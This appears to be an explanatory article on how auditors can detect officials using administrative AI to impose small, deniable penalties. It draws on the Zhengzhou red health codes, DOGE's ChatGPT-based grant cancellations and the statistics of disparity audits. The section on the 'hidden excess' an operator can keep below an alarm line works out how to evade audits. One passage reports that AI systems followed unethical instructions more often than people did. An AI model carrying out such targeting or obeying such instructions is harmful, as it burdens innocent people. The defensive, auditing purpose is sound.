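# How to detect officials using AI systems to impose small, deniable penalties on people they disfavor

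## What is a deniable penalty, and what does AI change?

Administrative AI is software that makes, recommends or prioritizes decisions about individuals for a public body or a similar institution. A tax agency might use it to choose whom to audit, a welfare office to decide which claims need a second look, and a border service to pick travelers for extra questions. The operator is whoever controls the system while it runs, whether a clerk with a login, a unit, an agency's leadership or a contractor. An operator can abuse the system to penalize people he or she dislikes in ways too small to look like persecution.

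A deniable penalty is a small burden on one person that falls within the normal range of decisions and so has a plausible innocent explanation. For example, a permit takes eleven weeks when most take six, or a benefits office asks a woman to prove her identity for the third time in a year. A prisoner loses a visiting slot, or a charity gets an audit. All of these happen every day to people whom nobody is targeting. The disfavored group is the people the operator wants to burden. They may belong to a recognized group, such as a party or a religion, or they may be people on a private list who have nothing in common except that they annoyed someone.

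A penalty is easier to deny when its base rate is high. The base rate is how often the same burden falls on comparable people who are not targets. Suppose an office asks 5% of ordinary applicants for an extra document, and an operator quietly raises the rate to 10% for people on a private list. Out of every hundred people on the list, about ten get the request, and about five of those would have got it anyway, so there is about a 50% chance that the targeting caused any one request. If the base rate is *b*, the rate for targets is *p*, and the targeting only adds burdens, then the share of the targets' burdens that the targeting caused is (*p* − *b*)/*p*. When *b* is close to zero, that share is close to one, and an innocent explanation is hard to defend. When *b* is high, an operator can add many burdens and still plausibly attribute each one to routine practice.

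### Who the operator is

How easily a penalty can be detected depends a lot on what else the operator controls, and a lone employee works inside systems that other people run. Langton's *Husband puts his wife on terrorist watch list* describes a British immigration officer who put his own wife on a terrorist watch list while she was visiting her family in Pakistan, which kept her out of the country for three years. The official reason was that her presence was "not conducive to the public good". Her name turned up when the officer applied for promotion and his family went through a routine security check. Time reports that he confessed, and the Home Office confirmed that it had sacked him. This was an easy case to detect because the officer had no power over the vetting that caught him, but it still took three years and might have taken longer if he hadn't applied for promotion.

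A unit is harder to catch because its members can agree on an explanation, they keep the everyday records of the work, and the supervisor who would normally question an odd decision may have ordered it. But inspectors, auditors and other departments are still outside the unit.

The hardest case is a leadership that also controls the records and the auditors, because it can decide what the system logs, how long the logs last, who examines them and what outsiders see. A recent American lawsuit gives some idea of the difficulty. In April 2025, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an office set up under President Trump to cut federal spending, terminated more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal funding agency. When grantees sued, the government gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of the decision. McMahon (2026), *Opinion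 and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, the federal court ruling in the grantees' favor, notes that none of the 27 showed how anyone had selected the grants. After the judge ordered a fuller search, about 3,700 more documents appeared, and they revealed keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. The cancellations were open and on a huge scale, so they were not deniable penalties, but it still took a federal lawsuit to learn how the grants had been selected.

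One thing cuts the other way. A bigger scheme has traditionally needed more people, and any of them might talk.

### Where targeting can enter

An operator has several places to put a thumb on the scale, and each leaves a different kind of trace.

- A list of names is the simplest. The software checks each person against the list and treats a match differently. The British watch list worked like this. Whoever finds the list has most of the case.
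- The operator can change a threshold. Say the software gives each file a risk score and staff examine everything above 80. Lowering the line to 60 for one district, or for one type of organization, sends many more of its files to examination, and every one of them really did score above the line in force.
- Where the system runs on a language model (software that produces text in response to written instructions, called a prompt), one added sentence in the prompt can do the job. It might tell the model to be especially careful with applicants who have filed complaints.
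- Training data offers a slower route. A model that learns from past decisions will pick up whatever pattern they contain, so an operator can feed it cases in which reviewers marked the disfavored group as suspicious. No rule anywhere then mentions the group, and reading the code will not reveal it.
- The order of a queue needs no adverse decision at all. Some files just keep sinking.
- With a manual override, the software does its work honestly and a person changes the result afterward. If the system records overrides, this is among the easier methods to trace.

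Operators can combine these. At the humanities endowment, DOGE staff used both a list of keywords and a prompt.

### The red codes of Zhengzhou

The fullest public example of a unit using such a system against a list of people comes from Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province in central China, in June 2022. China was then controlling movement through a phone app that showed each user a colored health code. The app required real-name registration, according to the South China Morning Post's *Fears of data abuse as Chinese health code turns red*, so each code belonged to an identifiable person. A green code let its holder into shops, stations and offices. The rules reserved red codes for people with Covid-19 and their close contacts. A red code barred its holder from public venues and transport and often led to quarantine. This was a heavier burden than a slow permit, but officials had a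 ready medical excuse for it.

The red codes went to customers of four rural banks in Henan that had shut their online services and stopped paying out in April. According to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov't Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022), the freeze reportedly affected some 1 million savers and tens of billions of yuan. Hundreds of depositors protested outside the provincial banking regulator in late May and planned to return on Monday, June 13.

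*China's bank run victims planned to protest* (Gan) describes what happened to one depositor, a tech worker from Beijing named Liu. He had tested negative the day before, and his health code was green when he traveled. It turned red when he scanned the QR code at the exit of Zhengzhou station. Police took him to a quarantine hotel, which held about 40 depositors with red codes by evening. The next afternoon, police and local officials escorted him to a train home and let him skip every scan on the way, because a red code would have kept him out of the station. They probably would not have put him on a train if they had thought he was infectious.

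The depositors worked out what was happening by comparing their codes with other people's. Two who had traveled with family members told Sixth Tone that only their own codes had turned red. A teacher named Qiu, who had stayed at home in another province, scanned a photo of a Zhengzhou QR code that a fellow depositor had posted in a chat, and his code turned red too. When he scanned the same photo with his wife's phone, her code was green. AP's *Residents say China used health tracker for crowd control* (2022) describes another depositor who scanned the shared photo from home and also got a red code. These tests were crude, but Qiu's was a good one because he used the same photo for two people in the same household, and the obvious difference between them was that he had money in the bank.

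Relatives sometimes got red codes too. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, a depositor says the codes of four family members on her household registration turned red along with hers. Somebody may have matched the names by household in her case, but no official has said whether this happened.

Officials gave innocent explanations. The city hotline told Qiu about a database error. The epidemic office of one city district said that red codes had gone only to people who failed to report their arrival three days ahead. Two depositors answered that they had reported on time, and the rule makes no sense for people who never left home. Still, either excuse might have worked against a single complainant. In November 2021 Xie Yang, a human rights lawyer in the city of Changsha, wrote that his code had turned red on the morning of a flight to visit the mother of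 an imprisoned journalist. He may have been targeted, but he had only one red code and no group of similar cases to compare it with, and his case never became a scandal like Zhengzhou's.

Press coverage led to an inquiry in Zhengzhou, and on June 22 the city's Communist Party discipline commission announced that Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin had decided on the red codes "without authorization", according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022). Feng and Zhang were the head and deputy head of the "social control" department in the city's epidemic headquarters. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* also identifies Feng as a senior official of the city's Party commission for political and legal affairs and Zhang as the head of its Communist Youth League. They had three others carry out the decision: Zhao Yong and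 Chen Chong, who handled social stability and health code management, and Yang Yaohuan, the deputy manager of a local data company.

The commission counted 1,317 depositors who got red codes. Only 446 of them had scanned a code in Zhengzhou. The other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned pictures that people sent them. Those 871 are the most damaging part of the story, because a measure meant to keep infected people from moving around a city should not flag people outside it. They were flagged because of who they were. The proper rate of red codes among healthy people with no infected contacts is about zero, so the formula above attributes nearly all of these codes to the targeting. The method may not have been entirely automatic, though. Chen reports in *Red card for officials over Henan red code drama* that some people arrived with green codes that turned red only after someone identified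 them as depositors with a grievance.

The commission removed Feng from his Party and government posts. It demoted Zhang and gave her a serious warning. Chen Chong received a serious demerit, and Zhao and Yang received ordinary demerits. By August 2024, however, Zhang was Party secretary of the city's culture and tourism bureau, according to Caixin Global's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024).

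The announcement did not explain how the officials got the banks' customer details. Its claim that they acted "without authorization" is also hard to assess, because the commission that found no one higher up responsible was part of the same city's Party apparatus. Feng and Zhang may well have acted on their own, but if they did not, this inquiry was unlikely to show it.

On July 7 and 8, some depositors' codes turned red again, including those of several people far from Henan. *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reports about ten cases in other provinces, with a pop-up message attributing the color to a Henan risk rating. One woman told Sixth Tone that her code turned green within minutes of a call to the Zhengzhou hotline (*Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code*, 2022). The city's data bureau blamed "technical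 issues" during an overnight upgrade, while a hotline operator at the provincial health commission blamed a switch of systems (Global Times, *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'*, 2022). One depositor said that around 400 of them had been planning to arrive in Zhengzhou that Friday.

The July episode could have been a glitch. If June's list of names was still in the database, a clumsy upgrade might have reactivated it and affected only depositors. A deliberate second attempt would have looked the same to people who could see only the color on their phones. Officials were named and punished for the June episode because more than a thousand people had the same story and an investigator got officials to account for it. July's episode had fewer victims and was fixed quickly, and it is still unclear what happened.

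None of this used modern AI, and a spreadsheet could have done the matching. As far as the official findings show, some people chose the targets and others had the software show those targets a color.

### What modern AI adds

Suppose Feng and Zhang had wanted to burden the banks' critics instead of their customers. Banks have lists of their customers, but nobody keeps a list of critics, so somebody would have had to read thousands of posts and letters to make one. With a language model, that sort of reading takes little work. At the humanities endowment, DOGE employee Justin Fox ran 1,162 grant descriptions through ChatGPT with a standard prompt that began "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" (diversity, equity and inclusion). He asked for a yes or no and a brief explanation, but did not define DEI for the model. Fox had no background in the humanities or in grant administration.

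The results were poor. McMahon cites a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes, which ChatGPT labeled as DEI. Officials spared only about 40 of the previous administration's grants, so the model may have mattered less for choosing targets than for supplying a written reason for each. Supplying reasons could also be the more valuable use for deniable penalties. An operator could have a model write a different, plausible and well-phrased lawful reason to delay each file on a list. Lawyers call a stated lawful reason that hides the real one a pretext.

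AI also reduces the number of people whose cooperation an operator needs. In Zhengzhou it took five people, including the two who gave the order. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions, points out that a government has to avoid antagonizing its own security forces too much, and that automating those forces weakens this restraint. Something similar should hold in a benefits office when software replaces the clerks who might refuse an order or remember it later. Software also refuses less often than people do. In the experiments of *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), machines were far more likely than people to carry out fully unethical instructions, and adding explicit prohibitions for the task reduced this but usually did not end it. These experiments are only indirect evidence here, because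 they did not involve officials punishing anyone and newer models may behave differently.

The third change is randomness. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same file can lead to a request for another document on Monday and be approved on Tuesday. The Zhengzhou scheme was easy to spot partly because depositors in different provinces could scan the same picture and get the same red code. A prompt that makes a model slightly stricter with certain people would produce a pattern more like the 10% against 5% in the example above, where half the targets' burdens are ordinary bad luck and no victim can tell whether theirs was.

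But the same technology also gives investigators new evidence, because a prompt is written down, while a hostile clerk may never record their dislike. The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs in the humanities case, has put the evidence from the lawsuit online. The exhibits listed in ACLS (2026) include the full wording of Fox's prompt, the spreadsheet of ChatGPT's answers and a "Detection List" of keywords such as "gay", "tribal" and "melting pot", so anyone can now read the criterion that the officials applied. According to SDNY Blog, the government described ChatGPT in court as a mere "intermediary step", but the judge rejected this because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

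An investigator can also rerun the same case through the system with one detail changed, much as Qiu did with his wife's phone, and can repeat the test a thousand times. This wouldn't work with a clerk, who would remember the first file and might guess the purpose of the second. But the investigator needs the same model, prompt and settings that the operator used on the day, and it is usually the operator who has them.

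## How many cases does it take for small penalties to show in the statistics?

An auditor who cannot access the operator's model or prompt can still count penalties and run a disparity audit, a statistical comparison of how often a burden falls on one group and on comparable people. A handful of cases was enough in Zhengzhou, but the auditor needs many more when the burden is routine.

### The basic test

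Take again the office that asks 5% of people for an extra document. This time it is a benefits office, and the operator raises the rate to 8% for a disfavored group of 2,000 people. An auditor who knows the base rate and the members of the group can proceed like this:

1. Multiply the size of the group by the base rate to get the expected count. Here that is 2,000 × 0.05 = 100 requests.
2. Work out how far the count would stray from 100 by luck. The usual measure is the standard deviation. For independent yes-or-no decisions it equals √(n·p₀·q₀), where n is the number of people, p₀ is the base rate and q₀ is 1 − p₀. Here it is about 9.7, so roughly two thirds of fairly treated groups of this size would get between 90 and 110 requests.
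3. Subtract the expected count from the actual one and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the z-score. A rate of 8% produces about 160 requests, so z is 60/9.7, or about 6.2.
4. Compare z with an alarm line chosen in advance. If the line is 1.645, a fair office will set off a false alarm about 5% of the time. Statisticians call this a one-sided test at the 5% level, because only extra burdens count.

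Luck alone would produce 160 or more requests about once in a hundred million tries, so the auditor can be very confident that luck alone does not explain the result.

In a smaller group of 200, the auditor expects 10 requests with a standard deviation of 3.1, and the operator's 8% rate produces about 16 on average. A count of 16 gives a z of about 1.9, which is above the alarm threshold. But almost half the time, the operator will by chance send 15 or fewer, which is too few to trigger the alarm.

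With 50 people, the operator sends about four requests where the auditor expects 2.5. About a quarter of fairly treated groups of 50 would get at least four. The result isn't significant at the 5% level until there are six requests, and at the operator's 8% rate, a group of 50 gets six or more only about one time in five.

These chances of detecting a real difference of a given size (nearly certain for 2,000 people, a little over half for 200 and about a fifth for 50) are called the test's statistical power. The *Reference Guide on Statistics and Research Methods* (Kaye and Stern, 2025), a chapter of a manual for American judges, warns that when a study with low power finds nothing, "inconclusive" is a fairer description than "negative". An agency that checks 50 files and reports no significant disparity may be honest, but it has learned very little, because a check that small would miss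 a real difference of this size about four times in five.

### How large the group has to be

An auditor can work out the necessary size beforehand. Write p₁ for the rate among targets and q₁ for 1 − p₁. The alarm line, expressed as a rate, is p₀ + zα√(p₀q₀/n), where zα is 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate. For 80% power, the targets' rate has to lie above that line by 0.84 of its own standard deviations, and this second number is zβ. So the auditor needs p₁ − zβ√(p₁q₁/n) to equal the line. Solving for n gives

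n = (zα√(p₀q₀) + zβ√(p₁q₁))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

This is the one-sided formula from *Sample sizes required*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency. The page is written for factory managers who want to know whether their defect rate has gone up. For rates of 5% and 8%, the formula gives about 380 people. The last column of the table is for an auditor who has to search 1,000 groups, a harder task explained below.

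| Rate for targets, against a base rate of 5% | People needed, one known group | People needed in the targeted group, 1,000 groups searched |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 3,120 | 10,980 |
| 8% | 380 | 1,290 |
| 10% | 150 | 480 |

The gap between the targets' rate and the ordinary rate matters most because the sample-size formula squares it. If the ordinary rate is 5%, an operator who penalizes 6% of targets instead of 8% adds only a third as many extra penalties per person, but the auditor needs about eight times as many people to detect them. A high ordinary rate also makes detection harder. If the office asks 30% of ordinary claimants for the document and 33% of the targets, the auditor needs about 1,470 people to detect the same three-point rise.

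The formula treats the counts as if they followed a bell curve, which is a poor approximation for small groups. NIST gives a correction that adds 1/(p₁ − p₀) people, or about 33 in the 8% example. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) built a test for groups too small for the approximation and mapped what they call its resolution limits. If a system turns down 30% of the population, a group of 10 needs at least six refusals before the disparity is significant. If the system turns down 90%, a group needs at least 35 members for the disparity to be significant, even if all of them are refused. They also criticize the common practice of flagging any gap above a fixed cutoff, because it treats a group of 10 the same as a group of 10,000.

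### Searching many groups

So far the auditor has known whom to check, but often the auditor doesn't know whom the operator dislikes and has to test one group after another, such as members of each party, residents of each district, and people who filed complaints. Each test of a fairly treated group still has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 1,000 such tests produce an average of 50 false alarms. Kaye and Stern illustrate this with a coin. Ten heads in the first ten tosses are strong evidence that the coin is biased, but someone who tosses a fair coin a few thousand times will probably get ten heads in a row at some point.

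The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 1,000 groups, the rate for each test falls from 5% to 0.005%, and the alarm line rises from 1.645 to about 3.89 standard deviations. The group of 2,000, with its z of 6.2, is still well above the line, but the group of 200 no longer reaches it. The targeted group now needs about 1,290 members for 80% power.

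*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses a less strict correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged groups instead of the chance of any false alarm. The auditor computes each group's p-value, the chance that luck alone would produce a disparity at least as large as the one observed, and ranks the groups from smallest p-value to largest. The auditor then finds the last group in that order whose p-value is no more than 5% × rank / number of groups, and flags it and every group before it. The guarantee assumes that the groups do not overlap and that the auditor knows the reference rate.

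This procedure helps when an office mistreats many groups at once. It helps much less when an operator disfavors a single group, because that group will usually be at or near rank one, and the threshold at rank one is 5%/1,000, the same as Bonferroni's. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) points out that in an office that targets nobody, both approaches limit the chance of raising any flag at all, because every flag there is false.

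Both corrections cover only groups that the auditor thinks of and can identify in the data, and many agencies don't record things like party or religion.

### How much harm can hide

Now take the operator's side. How many extra penalties can an operator impose before the alarm is likely to sound? The line lies zα standard deviations above the expected count, so the excess that fits under it is

hidden excess = zα√(n·p₀·q₀)

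For 2,000 people this is 1.645 × 9.7, or about 16 extra requests, and for 200,000 people it is about 160. The hidden excess grows with the square root of the caseload, so it is only ten times larger when the caseload is a hundred times larger.

A big agency can hide more penalties in total than a small one, but it has to spread them more thinly. Adding 16 requests among 2,000 people raises the rate by 0.8 percentage points, while adding 160 among 200,000 raises it by only 0.08 points. An operator who applies an 8% rate to everybody in a large group will get caught. Even 16 is too many for a careful operator in the smaller office, because an excess that averages exactly 16 will exceed the alarm threshold about half the time. To hold the risk of an alarm to 20%, that operator would have to stop at seven or eight extra requests.

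The same square root appears in research on hiding signals in random noise. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, describe how the length of a message that can pass unnoticed grows only with the square root of the number of times the sender uses the channel. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) proves a closer analogue, in which one person slips extra jobs into a queue and another watches how busy the server is. The number of jobs that can stay hidden again grows with the square root of the amount observed, and if the number added grows any faster, the watcher can reliably detect them.

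These results assume that the watcher knows what the noise normally looks like. In a disparity audit that means knowing the base rate, which auditors usually have to estimate from people outside the group. If the comparison group is only as large as the target group, they need about 830 people in each, instead of the 380 targets they need when the base rate is known. Most agencies have plenty of other claimants to compare against, so this is not a serious obstacle.

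A comparison group that differs from the targets in some relevant way is a worse problem, because more data will not fix it. Suppose the auditor cannot tell whether a fair rate for the targets would be 5% or 5.5%, since they might have some lawful reason to get more requests. An unfair increase of half a percentage point could then go undetected. That is 10 extra requests among 2,000 people but 1,000 among 200,000, far more than the 160 that the square-root law allows. Bouette and colleagues also note that the law may fail when the watcher is unsure of the noise.

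*Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) illustrates why collecting data for longer does not correct a biased estimate. In its example, a model update had widened the gap between two groups by five percentage points, but a standard way of estimating the change gave about three on average. Ten periods of data reduced the random scatter to about a third of its original size but left the average at about three, so the auditor would have become steadily more certain of the wrong number.

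The standard deviation calculation also assumes that cases are independent, so that the outcome of one claimant's request gives no information about another's. But one strict clerk may handle a whole neighborhood, or a software fault may affect everyone who applied on the same day, and an auditor who ignores this correlation will accuse fair offices too often. Suppose the office processes files in batches of 20, and the correlation between decisions in a batch is 0.05. The standard adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, which makes the standard deviation about 40% larger. The z-score for the 2,000 cases falls from 6.2 to 4.4, which is still high enough to trigger the alarm, but the z-score for the 200 falls from 1.9 to 1.4, which is not.

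### Watching month by month

An auditor who follows an office all year wants to raise the alarm as soon as there is enough evidence, but running the basic test on each month's cases is another form of repeated testing. If the office is fair, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%, within a year, and about 95% within five years. The auditor could keep the total under 5% by allowing a 2.5% chance of a false alarm in the first month and halving it every month after that. By the twelfth month, though, the allowed chance is about 0.001%, so the test is unlikely to catch an operator who starts late.

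*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) brought a better method to fairness audits, based on work in statistics that goes back to the 1940s. In it, an imaginary skeptic bets that the system is unfair. In a simplified version for the benefits office, the skeptic starts with $1 and stakes everything on each target's case before seeing the result. If the target gets a request, the money is multiplied by 1.6 (8% divided by 5%). If not, it is multiplied by 0.968 (92% divided by 95%). In a fair office the average factor is 0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1, so the skeptic makes no profit on average.

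A theorem called Ville's inequality then guarantees that in a fair office the skeptic's money has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching $20. So the auditor can check every day and raise the alarm at $20 without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If the operator really is using 8%, reaching $20 takes about 400 cases on average, close to the 380 the ordinary test needs. The auditor doesn't have to choose a number of cases in advance, and harsher targeting triggers the alarm sooner.

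The version Chugg and colleagues tested does not need a known base rate. It compares one person from each group at a time and adjusts the size of the bet to the results so far. The expected wait grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap makes the wait about four times as long. In experiments on credit, census and insurance data, betting nearly always raised the alarm sooner than batch testing with a shrinking false-alarm allowance. Uncorrected batch tests were faster in a few cases, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%.

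The method also works when a fair system turns unfair partway through, as long as the gap then persists. Chugg and colleagues give no guarantee for a gap that opens and closes again, so an operator who burdens people for three weeks before an election and then stops might well escape detection.

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is an older technique that is better suited to sudden changes. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing medical risk models, uses one. In each period, the monitor takes the gap between two groups, subtracts the usual gap and a small allowance, and adds the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero, so a long stretch of fair treatment can't offset later penalties. A CUSUM left running long enough will eventually give a false alarm even if nothing changes, so *KAISEN* reports the average time between false alarms as well as the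 delay in catching a real change.

Auditors also have to decide how much disparity to tolerate, since two groups will rarely have exactly the same rate. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) builds a step-by-step test around such a tolerance for auditors who can query a system only a limited number of times. When the true gap was close to the tolerance, the audit often ended without a verdict. The formulas of Chugg and colleagues suggest that if an auditor ignores gaps of up to two percentage points, an operator who adds three will take at least nine times as long to detect, on average, as with no tolerance, because the gap exceeds the limit by only one point. An operator who knows the limit can avoid detection by staying within it.

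### A short list of names

Suppose the operator targets 50 personal enemies among 200,000 claimants and raises their rate of document requests from 5% to 8%. On average, the targets get 4 requests instead of 2.5, and the office as a whole sends 10,001.5 instead of 10,000. Chance typically moves the office's total by about 97 in either direction.

Harsher treatment is not much easier to detect. If the operator sent a request to all 50 people, the total would rise by 47.5, or half a standard deviation. The operator would have to penalize everyone on a list of about 170 before the average total reached the alarm line. Nor can the auditor test every possible list, because there are about 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose 50 people from 200,000, too many for any multiple-comparisons correction to work.

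A cleverer test would not get around this. Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin (2013), in *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression*, studied a similar problem in genetics, where a few rare variants among many may affect a disease. Put in terms of penalties, they proved that if each person faces one yes-or-no decision and the unknown targets number well below the square root of the population, every possible test becomes useless as the population grows, however strong the effect. The square root of 200,000 is about 447. Their proof assumes a base rate of one half, but the reasoning carries over to an office where everybody has the same 5% rate. With one decision per person and no idea who is on the list, the auditor has nothing to go on but the total. (It does not carry over to a base rate of zero, where a single penalty is suspicious.)

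Repeated decisions make small penalties easier to detect. Mukherjee and colleagues found that detection becomes possible again when the effect is strong enough and the number of decisions per person is well above the logarithm of the population, which here is about 12. Suppose every claimant faces 12 decisions a year and one woman gets document requests in six of them. For a person picked in advance, the chance of six or more is about one in 90,000. Among 200,000 claimants, however, about two people will have such a year by chance, so finding her by searching the database is only weak evidence that she was targeted. Fifty people with years like hers would stand out. Fifty people whose request rate was 8% instead of 5% would not, because each would get about one request a year on average instead of 0.6.

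The calculation changes if the auditor has the names of the people targeted. Fifty known people with 12 decisions each make 600 decisions, and a rate of 8% produces about 48 requests where the auditor expects 30. That gives a z-score of about 3.4, but the real evidence is somewhat weaker because decisions about the same person are seldom independent. Someone with a messy file, for example, will get repeated requests. The names have to come from outside the statistics, perhaps from a leak, a witness, or victims who find one another, as the depositors in Henan did.

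## When is a disparity evidence of targeting?

Even with the right names, an auditor can conclude from a high count only that luck is a poor explanation. The cause may still be innocent. Suppose the benefits office asks 4% of employees and 12% of self-employed people for an extra document, because self-employed people's earnings are harder to verify. If one claimant in eight is self-employed, the overall rate is 5%. In a small-business party where half the members are self-employed, the same rules produce a rate of 8%, so 2,000 members would get about 160 requests and set off the same alarm as before, although nobody has targeted them. Statisticians call this confounding, which occurs when some other trait, here self-employment, is more common in the group and also makes the burden more likely.

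Confounding can hide targeting too. The members of a teachers' union are all employees, so their fair rate is 4%. An operator who raises their rate to 5% gives them a quarter more requests than they should get, but their rate then equals the office's average.

Totals can also hide unequal treatment at one step of a long process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found that women made up 51.5% of the people who registered and 49.8% of those who got jobs, which is not a statistically significant difference. But when the audit examined each step, it found five disparities. For full-time jobs, women were shortlisted at about 76% of the rate for men. The audit traces these gaps to a mixture of job openings, analysts' keywords, filters and employers' choices, so they are not evidence of intent. But a hostile operator could hide a penalty in the same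 way, such as by holding a permit for two months before approving it, because the totals would count it as an approval.

### Comparing like with like

The usual remedy for confounding is a statistical control. The auditor compares employed party members with other employees, and self-employed members with other self-employed people. When there are many traits to control for, a regression can estimate the gap that remains between people who match on everything recorded. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) points out that researchers use such comparisons in nearly every field where they study discrimination, and generally assume that they have all the relevant information. That assumption is often wrong. For example, a clerk may have seen a smudged payslip or heard an evasive answer that nobody entered in the database.

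Adding controls can hide bias, because some of the controls may contain it. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a lender avoids minority borrowers by refusing loans in the neighborhoods where they live. An analyst who controls for neighborhood will compare people in the same neighborhood, find that the lender treats them alike, and miss the discrimination.

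Controlling for a risk score can hide targeting that is built into the score. Suppose the benefits office asks for a document whenever a file scores above 80, and the operator has secretly added 20 points to every party member's score. An auditor who compares members to nonmembers with the same score will find no disparity, because the request depends only on the score. The agency can truthfully say that it treats people with equal scores equally.

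The auditor should instead control for the chance that a check would find an error. The auditor has to estimate that chance from past checks, which cover only the files the office chose to check. If the office has been checking party members more often, it will also have found more of their errors. Checking a random sample of files avoids this problem, but few offices do much random checking.

*A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) argues for setting a separate tolerance for each population when judging the gap that remains after these adjustments. Its method estimates how large a disparity a fair system would produce among the same people, and flags the real system only if its disparity is very probably larger. This would help with the small-business party, provided the model of a fair system includes self-employment.

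### The outcome test

The economist Gary Becker proposed getting around the missing controls by looking at the results of the decisions. If an office checks party members on weaker grounds than other people, a smaller share of the checks on members should find anything. The auditor can compare these rates without knowing what the clerks saw when they decided whom to check.

The test has a well-known flaw, which statisticians call the problem of inframarginality. The auditor wants to know the threshold of suspicion at which the office checks a file, but sees only the average result for all the files it checked. That average also depends on how many files were far above the threshold. Suppose there are three kinds of file: spotless ones, doubtful ones of which 20% contain an error, and bad ones of which 60% do. The office normally checks only the doubtful and bad files.

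| Whose files | Doubtful files checked | Bad files checked | Spotless files checked | Checks that find an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary claimants | 100 | 100 | 0 | 80 of 200 (40%) |
| Party members, under the normal rule | 150 | 50 | 0 | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Union members, whom the operator targets | 50 | 100 | 25 | 70 of 175 (40%) |

The office treats the party members exactly like everyone else, but the outcome test suggests discrimination because more of their files are merely doubtful. The test shows no discrimination against the union, even though the operator harassed 25 of its members whose files were spotless.

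Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, examined 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that the outcome test can also mislead in practice. Their alternative, the threshold test, jointly estimates how risk is distributed in each group and how much suspicion was enough to trigger a search. It has to assume a general shape for the distribution of risk, but this is a milder weakness than the outcome test's. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* combines the outcome test with the ordinary comparison of rates. Under a common assumption about how risk differs between groups, at least one of the two must be right. So if an office checks one group more often than others and a smaller share of those checks finds a violation, an auditor has fairly good grounds for concluding that the office applied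 a lower standard of suspicion to that group.

The test has two further limits when penalties are deniable. It works only for burdens meant to find something, such as audits and searches, because a delay or a canceled visiting slot has no success rate. It also depends on what counts as an error, which the operator's own staff often decide. If they write up party members for trivial mistakes that they would forgive in others, the checks on members will look unusually productive.

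### A large disparity without evidence of intent

The best study of an unequal administrative burden is *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024). It used data on about 148 million US tax returns for 2014 and 780,000 audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The team included economists from the IRS and the Treasury, but even they could not look up a taxpayer's race, because the IRS does not collect it.

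They estimated it from each person's first name, surname and census block group, a small area of typically 600 to 3,000 people. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a taxpayer is Black is proportional to

P(Black) × P(first name | Black) × P(surname | Black) × P(place | Black)

where P(surname | Black), for instance, is the share of Black people who have that surname. Dividing by the sum of this product and the matching one for non-Black people turns it into a probability. The formula assumes that names and places are unrelated among people of the same race. This is probably false, but the results held up when the team used other methods.

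They then calculated the gap in two ways. The first counts a taxpayer with a 70% probability of being Black as 0.7 of a Black taxpayer and 0.3 of a non-Black one. This gives audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points, which is probably too small because each group includes some people who belong in the other. The second, a regression of audits on the probabilities, gives a gap of 1.34 points. This is probably too large, because people with distinctively Black names tend to be poorer and may be audited more for that reason. The true gap should lie between the two. To check this, the team matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race, and left out all information about voting and party. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else.

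Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment for low- and middle-income workers. Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits its claimants heavily, but this innocent explanation accounted for only about a fifth of the gap in the team's main breakdown. Among claimants alone, the IRS still audited Black taxpayers about three to four times as often as others. It audited Black claimants more often at every level of underpaid tax, so larger underpayments alone don't explain the difference.

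Elzayn and colleagues then used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to simulate other ways of choosing whom to audit. The overall audit rate for claimants is the same in every row.

| Basis for choosing EITC returns | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaim of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
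| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |

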